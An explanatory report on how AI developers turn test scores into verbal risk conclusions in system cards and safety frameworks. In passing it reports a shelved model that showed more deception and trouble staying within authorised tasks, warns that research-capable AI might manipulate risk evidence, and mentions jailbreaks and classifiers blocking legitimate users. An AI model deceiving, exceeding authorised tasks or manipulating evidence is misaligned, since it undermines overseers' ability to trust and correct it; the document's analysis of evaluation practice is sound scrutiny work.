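# How evaluation numbers become verbal risk conclusions in AI system cards

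## What a system card is and what its risk conclusions rest on

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its test results, describe its safeguards, and state conclusions about the risks of releasing it. Some developers call this document a model card, and researchers sometimes use "model report" for both, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) do in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The test results are mostly numbers, while the conclusions are mostly verbal, such as that a model "does not cross" a threshold, that a risk is "low", or that testers saw "no indication" of some ability. To get from the numbers to these conclusions, developers have to make several separate judgements that are not contained in the scores.

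Recent cards are long. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September, and runs to more than 200 pages. It reports on seven areas: catastrophic risks under Anthropic's own safety policy, cyber ability, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a computer by itself, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, stricter for the public and looser for vetted users, so Anthropic has to note which of the two it examined in each test. The word "system" fits because users get a model plus the controls around it.

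### From the model card to the system card

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper for a January 2019 conference on fairness in computing, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind tools such as face detectors, which researchers had found to fail more often on darker-skinned women. Their template had nine headings, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. They filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and another for one that detects toxic comments.

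Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers 32,000 of them and reports that they moderately affect how often people download the models.

In the original kind of card, the conclusion follows almost directly from the number. If a face detector misses one group far more often than another, the error rate is itself the harm, or very nearly. The harms now discussed at the front of a system card are rare and mostly hypothetical, such as a biological attack or a model that works against its developer. Nobody can run these harms as a test, so the developer measures something else and infers the risk from it.

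### Frameworks, thresholds, cut-offs, safeguards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

A capability threshold is a safety framework's verbal description of a capability that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

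A test cut-off is a score on one test from which the developer draws a stated inference, depending on whether the model scores above or below it. Reed and colleagues point out that human experts' score can serve as a cut-off in chemistry and biology, because a model that scores below it probably lacks the ability of concern. A model can pass a cut-off without crossing the threshold, which describes a real-world ability rather than a score on one test.

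Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the misuse of a model's capabilities. For models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempt from them, rewards for people who find ways around them, rapid response plans, and security against theft of the model.

A risk report is a periodic document that argues for risk ratings across all of a developer's models. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The system card for a single model then states whether that model changes the overall assessment.

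### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is what a model can do, a hazard is what someone could do with it, and a risk is how likely and how bad the resulting harm is. Cyber tests show the difference fairly well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both, so a model that can only exploit flaws is a smaller hazard when used by a novice than when used by someone who already has a list of unpatched flaws. The risk depends on further facts, such as how many such people there are and how quickly defenders repair their software. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying capability, but they are different hazards because a member of the public who asks Fable 5.1 for an attack is blocked.

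Developers often combine a capability comparison and a risk rating in one sentence. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from deploying it "remain low given our current mitigations". The comparison alone does not support the rating, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a weaker model that anyone can use may still pose more risk than a stronger one that few people can use. The rating depends on the mitigations. A month later, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on the grounds that the new model was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

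### The route from a task to a public sentence

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 briefly describes the company's process. Staff test several snapshots of a model during training, decide whether it crosses the thresholds in the RSP, and report the outcome in the system card and the risk report. The full route from evaluation number to verbal risk conclusion has seven steps, and at each one somebody adds a judgement that the number does not contain.

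1. Task. Testers choose something for the model to do, and judge that it calls for the same ability as the harm they worry about. ExploitBench, for example, presents a model with descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and asks it to build attacks from them. Whoever relies on it has decided that exploiting flaws matters, and that this engine can stand in for other software.

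2. Score. Testers settle how many attempts the model gets, with what tools, with safeguards on or off, and what counts as success. These are judgements about measurement, and they can move a score a long way. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for a complete attack, but its makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws permit one at all. A raw score of 60% could be close to perfect.

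3. Claim about capability. The developer now generalises from the test to an ability outside it. To do so it has to believe that its elicitation was good enough, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and training used to bring out the model's full ability. It also has to pick a baseline, the human or earlier-model score with which it compares the result. And it has to rule out saturation, the point at which scores are so high that the test no longer registers gains. Epoch AI found that many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to that point, which hid a real gap between the two models.

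4. Determination. This is the formal decision that a model has, has not or may have crossed a capability threshold. Other evidence joins the scores here, including expert probing and trials of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. The added judgement is partly about what the words of the threshold mean and partly about which way to lean in doubt. On CB-1, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and it treated the model as if it had.

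5. Risk rating. The developer gives the chance or expected size of a harm a verbal level such as "low". It adds beliefs about attackers, about how well the safeguards hold, and about how bad the outcome would be. A rating can change when no test score has: in its risk report of August 2026 Anthropic moved misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents and its own greater uncertainty.

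6. Release decision. Here the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear the cost of caution. With Claude Opus 5.5 Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards. Some legitimate users pay for that margin when the classifiers block them by mistake.

7. Public summary. Someone selects a few findings and words them for a wide audience. In the short safety paragraph near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company leads with the best scores of any model to date on its automated audit of behaviour. In the card's own summary it also reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. Both statements can be true, and a reader of the paragraph learns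 only the first. Hedges, the words that limit how strong, certain or broad a claim is, are also easy to lose at this step.

Developers do not always take every step between evaluation results and a risk conclusion. Anthropic explains that when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed it, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is a reasonable use of effort, and it means that a missing determination sometimes reflects caution rather than a gap in testing.

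### "No indication": a sentence on Claude Opus 5.5

In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reports that the model "meets or exceeds" Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber tests in the card. The next sentence, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities," is a claim about capability, the third step of the route. The summary mentions no cyber threshold and no determination, and moves directly to safeguards.

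One of the scores behind these sentences comes from CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular in which a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, Mythos 5.1 61.7% and Opus 5 53.0%, all with cyber safeguards switched off. For the two earlier models, Anthropic also reported results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Three weeks before Opus 5.5, it had said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

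So the reassuring sentence rests on Anthropic having looked for the ability and not found it, rather than on a low score or a rule-out, which is an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails something the capability would require. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the ability 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the reader's estimate to about 2%, but if they would catch it 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

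There is some reason to think the published tests are closer to the second case. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a description of a known flaw, so even a perfect score would show only that the model can handle known problems. OSS-Fuzz comes closer to testing invention, since models have to find the flaws themselves. But a model that can devise new kinds of attack could get the same pass rate on any of these tests as one that cannot. Anthropic's staff may have based the sentence on something else, such as expert reading of the model's output. That would be better evidence for this claim, but readers would need to see it described.

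The sentence about Opus 5.5 also depends heavily on what "novel" means. Epoch AI recounts that Mythos Preview found bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, but that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. If "novel" covers any previously unknown flaw, the sentence would be hard to defend, because Mythos Preview, an older and weaker model, had already shown the ability. The sentence is probably about new classes of attack or new techniques. It may well be right in that sense, but the reassurance is then much narrower than it sounds.

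To check the sentence, a reader would therefore need Anthropic's definition of "novel offensive capabilities", the tests or reviews that could have revealed them, and the result that would have changed the company's mind. Reed and colleagues use STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemistry and biology tests. It includes questions that also apply well here: which results would rule the capability in or out, how the testers elicited it, and what would falsify the conclusion. None of the three model reports from spring 2025 that they examined gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion.

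The reader would also need to know how each test was set up. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench. Opus 5 has since scored 53.0% on the same benchmark, although in July Anthropic judged its cyber capabilities to be weaker than Mythos 5's. The benchmark or the elicitation may have changed in between, or CyScenarioBench may rank models differently from the tests of exploitation, but the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

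Outside testing fills little of this gap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before release, but it studied how much the model might speed up AI research and did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

For most users, the hazard depends less on Opus 5.5's raw ability than on its safeguards because, as 三村 notes, Anthropic passes many sensitive cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses the same wording to describe how strong those safeguards are, saying it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". A reader would want to know how many people tried to find one, for how long, and what Anthropic counts as critical.

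## Who writes the capability thresholds and who decides a model has crossed one

AI developers write their own capability thresholds, and their own executives decide whether a model has crossed one. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to have safety frameworks, but the developers still choose the wording. Because most thresholds are described in words rather than as test scores, someone at the company also has to decide which test results would meet them.

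### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still quoting the framework's cyber wording in August 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and their wording below comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

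*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes to it. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
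|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons. CB-2: a stand-in for scarce experts in developing new ones | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without people | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
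| Cyber | No threshold | High: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster AI progress than in the past, or automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |

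The summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card gives no cyber determination because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them. OpenAI, by contrast, has widened its list, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyber attacks and weapons.

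The AI research row lists very different thresholds for what looks like the same subject. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. If both companies saw a threefold speed-up, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would still be short of Critical on that measure. A headline comparing the two determinations would mislead readers unless it gave the definitions.

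### The words that carry the judgement

CB-1 doesn't define how large an effect must be to count as "significantly". Suppose novices with a model complete a third more of a task than novices without one. One expert could fairly call that significant, and another could say it makes no practical difference because both groups would still fail to produce a weapon. Anthropic's staff have to choose between these readings with little guidance from the policy.

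OpenAI's "meaningful" has the same gap, though OpenAI does specify a baseline. Its High threshold for biology concerns help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023, and it gives no year for CB-1. A new model that offers no more help than last year's models can still offer much more than the tools of 2021, so the choice of year can determine whether a model crosses the threshold before anyone tests it.

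CB-2 is more definite than CB-1. It centers on whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds attackers back. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team it has in mind, with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred relevant specialists. Applying the threshold still requires judging whether expertise is the main barrier, which no test of a model can establish because it is a question about attackers. It also requires judging what counts as a substitute, since a model might match a leading specialist on nearly every question but fail on the few that a team would have hired the specialist to answer.

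The word "automating" is a problem in OpenAI's High threshold for cyber. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, points out that AI could greatly help human attackers well before it automates their work. Under a literal reading, such a model might stay below High even though it could do much of the damage the threshold is meant to prevent.

Some of the vague words favour caution. Anthropic's AI research threshold requires only a "plausible" case that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, so Anthropic can't conclude that a model falls below the threshold just because the cause is uncertain. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which specifies the size of the harm but not how likely it has to be.

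### From a sentence to a test cut-off

A threshold isn't measurable just because it contains a number. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate. Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the progress.

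To apply this, staff have to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. They also have to decide how precisely to read the result. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report imply a speed-up of 1.97. In the 9-fold example, that is a gain of about 76-fold a year, compared with the 81-fold that would count as double. Probably nobody can measure AI progress well enough to tell these apart.

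Anthropic once tied its thresholds more closely to tests. Its first policy, from 2023, named evaluations in advance and required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the first policy's first year, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder autonomy tests with ones it considered better, and had found that one set of evaluations was never designed to show the sixfold margin. Since the change, outsiders can no longer learn beforehand which score would count as a crossing. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet give such detail.

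Google DeepMind explicitly links its tests to its capability thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. Each of its early warning evaluations has an alert threshold, a test cut-off meant to flag a model before it reaches the Critical Capability Level. DeepMind chooses the cut-off and how often to test, and the evaluations give it time to prepare only if the cut-off is low enough and the tests are frequent enough.

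xAI, the maker of Grok, wrote numbers directly into its framework of August 2025. It set out to keep the rate at which its models answer restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20, and their rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK below 1 in 2. An outsider with the same questions could check these limits, which is a real advantage. But they are limits on behaviour, and they leave open what the model could do if its safeguards failed. xAI also has to pick the questions, and a 1-in-20 limit on easily recognised requests means much less than the same limit on disguised ones.

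### Who makes the determination

Anthropic's own specialists carry out the assessment and draft the risk report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. They afterwards share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

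The board and the trust only have to approve a risk report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being risky anyway. An extra check is sensible here because any company can make that argument about its rivals.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The officer decides how to interpret the policy. So the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also draft the threshold. This helps because they know best where the wording fails. It also means that when a model comes close to a threshold, they can either declare that it has crossed or propose new wording, and only new wording needs the board's approval.

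OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. A safety committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The process can move quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and it paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

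At Google DeepMind, under its 2025 frameworks, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response to an alert.

Under these arrangements, no outside evaluator can veto a determination or a release. Anthropic promises a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. Anthropic's executives, board or trust judge whether the public version omits such information. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and since April it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and he thinks it should ask for one next time.

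Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but Anthropic might have responded differently to a harsher review. Anthropic's own policy has better terms, under which reviewers may publish their concerns as long as they leave out confidential information.

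### An internal standard that stopped a release

As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results, not because of a capability threshold. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

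The High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, but these tests concern how it behaves, so someone who knew only the thresholds could not have predicted the decision. The case is fairly strong evidence that an internal standard can stop a commercial product weeks before its launch. It is much weaker evidence about how strict the standard is, because that depends on where the cut-off lay and how badly the model missed it. OpenAI also had a successor coming soon, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. It therefore had less to lose by holding back a model than a company with nothing else to offer.

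### How Anthropic reworded two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 and its AI research threshold in July, and it lists both changes at the front of its August risk report. The old thresholds described below come from the April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | Old text (April 2026) | New text (May and July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CB-2: kind of help | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
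| CB-2: who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists |
| CB-2: scale of harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| AI research: pace | Double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions | Double that rate, and also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without them |
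| AI research: where the trend leads | Continuing it "could lead to even greater acceleration" | Continuing it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic says it changed the CB-2 threshold because the new text tracks the threat better. The new threshold is broader in that it counts a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, where the old text required something far worse. But it may no longer count a model that greatly speeds up a team that already has a specialist, because the model doesn't replace anyone. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to treat the removal of expertise as a barrier as the main scenario, but worries about looking only at that path.

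Anthropic had already changed its AI research threshold once. In the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to AI capabilities as a whole or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, and extended the threshold to models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost.

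Both July edits to the threshold make it harder to cross. Suppose Anthropic would expect a 9-fold gain a year without AI's help, and the fastest sustained progress it ever saw without such help was 12-fold a year. The April text would require a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, and the July text a 12 × 12 = 144-fold gain.

Anthropic said it made the change to exclude cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays flat or slows because other sources of progress are drying up. It wants the threshold to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI and the pace keeps rising, and a flat pace gives less reason to expect this.

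That reasoning is coherent, but it leaves out Anthropic's warning, elsewhere in the same row of the policy, that AI systems at this stage might do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. If progress would be only half as fast without AI, AI is doing much of the work, even if the overall pace is not rising. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings covers part of this danger.

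The timing also invites suspicion, because the new wording took effect on 8 July and the August risk report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anything that meets the July wording also meets the April wording, so the case that the models had crossed the threshold would have been at least as strong under the April wording.

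### Do thresholds bend when models reach them?

Mowshowitz still takes the documents that set capability thresholds seriously, but he no longer reads them literally because of how he expects Anthropic and other leading developers to apply them. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He also expects the company to treat a model as having crossed if it is technically below the threshold but obviously risky in the way the rule was meant to catch.

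Mowshowitz objects to the first habit. Safety frameworks were originally meant to be if-then commitments, made before anyone knew which model would trigger them or what a developer would have to give up to honour them. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why that model shouldn't count. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and he wants developers to be willing to make some sacrifice to follow a rule even when it looks silly.

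Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to survive and spread autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require those safeguards. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy that no longer included the entry-level threshold.

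The February case also supports Mowshowitz's second prediction. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the risks of misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did not hold itself to the threshold, but it did much of this work anyway by publishing a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, because it no longer wanted to rely on its subjective ruling alone.

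Developers have a reasonable case for revising their thresholds. They wrote the first ones before models with these abilities existed, and some of the guesses were bad. Ambiguous wording needs to be clarified, and staff often notice the ambiguity only when they try to apply a threshold to a real model. A bad threshold also harms safety, because it takes up the time of people who could be working on a more serious danger.

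Another argument concerns commitments that a company can't keep alone. The February rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, is sympathetic because it considers honesty about constraints better than a promise the company won't follow. This is a good argument for openly withdrawing a promise but a weaker one for redefining a threshold, because a company can admit that a model has crossed the threshold and still explain why it won't pause.

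Not all of Anthropic's revisions made its thresholds easier to avoid. It added a threshold for weapons help to state programmes in 2025, lowered the scale of harm in CB-2, and in April added a second way to meet the AI research threshold. The July edits are the hardest to defend on timing. Yet Zinner reports that in a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the same AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for firmer data, but crossing it now had fewer consequences because the policy no longer contained the pledge to pause.

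The November determination also exposed a gap in the drafting. The day before, Anthropic had stated in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because expected progress across the company is enough to meet the threshold. But the duty to seek external review applies when a particular model crosses it, so on a literal reading, Anthropic can meet the threshold without triggering the review.

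Developers could answer much of Mowshowitz's objection with little extra work. For one reporting cycle after rewording a threshold, they could state whether their models cross the old version as well as the new one. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed the result.

### How twelve frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

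Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores against nuclear-industry standards are unsurprising in a field this young. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use at any company for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

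Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would not have raised OpenAI's score. Anthropic's 34% predates the February rewrite of its policy, so it does not assess the current version.

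Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a log, which helps, but readers still need to compare the policy versions themselves. Under the February policy, "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report. In April, Anthropic promised instead to seek "comprehensive internal feedback", without requiring that it come from separate reviewers. In the log, Anthropic mentions a change in how it uses internal feedback and describes the April revisions as "mostly clarificatory".

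## From a test score to a claim about what the model can do

Test scores are weaker evidence of what a model can do than they appear, because the testers' choices can change both the score and its meaning. Several clear examples come from 2025, when a few outsiders went through the developers' reports number by number.

### Elicitation and tools

METR built RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, it reported a score of 0.24 on part of the set, against 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out the mismatch in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The two scores for Sonnet 3.6 differ by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic reported between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7.

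Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may have been a good reason. Either way, a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought Sonnet 3.7 was about half as good at these tasks as METR had already found its predecessor to be.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes another case, which shows how much the tools alone contributed. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% was accurate for the model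 with poor scaffolding. AI Lab Watch notes that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta was still wrong to argue that its tests had ruled them out.

Safety training causes a different elicitation problem, because a model that refuses to answer a biology question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. SecureBio, which makes several commonly used biology tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of them. On the questions they answered, both outscored the pre-release model that SecureBio was examining. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its raw score is 28% and its score corrected for refusals is 70%. The score it would get if it answered every question may lie in between, since the questions it answers may be the easier ones.

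Outsiders who tested Claude Fable 5 could end up measuring the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who did not search the log could publish a blend of two models' scores under one name. Most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged prompt got a refusal. Those testers could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

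To deal with refusals in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the usual safety training, in its expert probing and several biology tests. It reports that this snapshot still sometimes refused or underperformed. It also suspects that some of the weaknesses the experts found, such as poor scientific calibration, are worse in the snapshot than in the released model. Those weaknesses are Anthropic's main grounds for placing the model below CB-2, so using the snapshot, which was meant to prevent one kind of underestimate, may have introduced another. Anthropic says it also saw these weaknesses in the final version and that the issue modestly lowers its confidence. It gave a much less complete account of elicitation for Sonnet 3.7.

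### How many attempts count

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, where the model had one attempt at the tasks. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Which figure is more useful depends on the user. AI Lab Watch argues for several attempts, because in real work people often get many tries or can easily pick the best of several outputs. That is plausible for programming, where a person can run the code and see whether it works, but less so where each failure wastes weeks of laboratory work or the user can't recognise a good answer. So when testers choose a number of attempts, they also assume something about who will use the model and for what.

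Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially without much difficulty. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% if it had only one try. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving their models one try at AI research tasks.

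A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing both figures. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every try, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). Its much lower actual score suggests that many of the tasks it failed were beyond its ability, while hardly any tasks were beyond Astra's.

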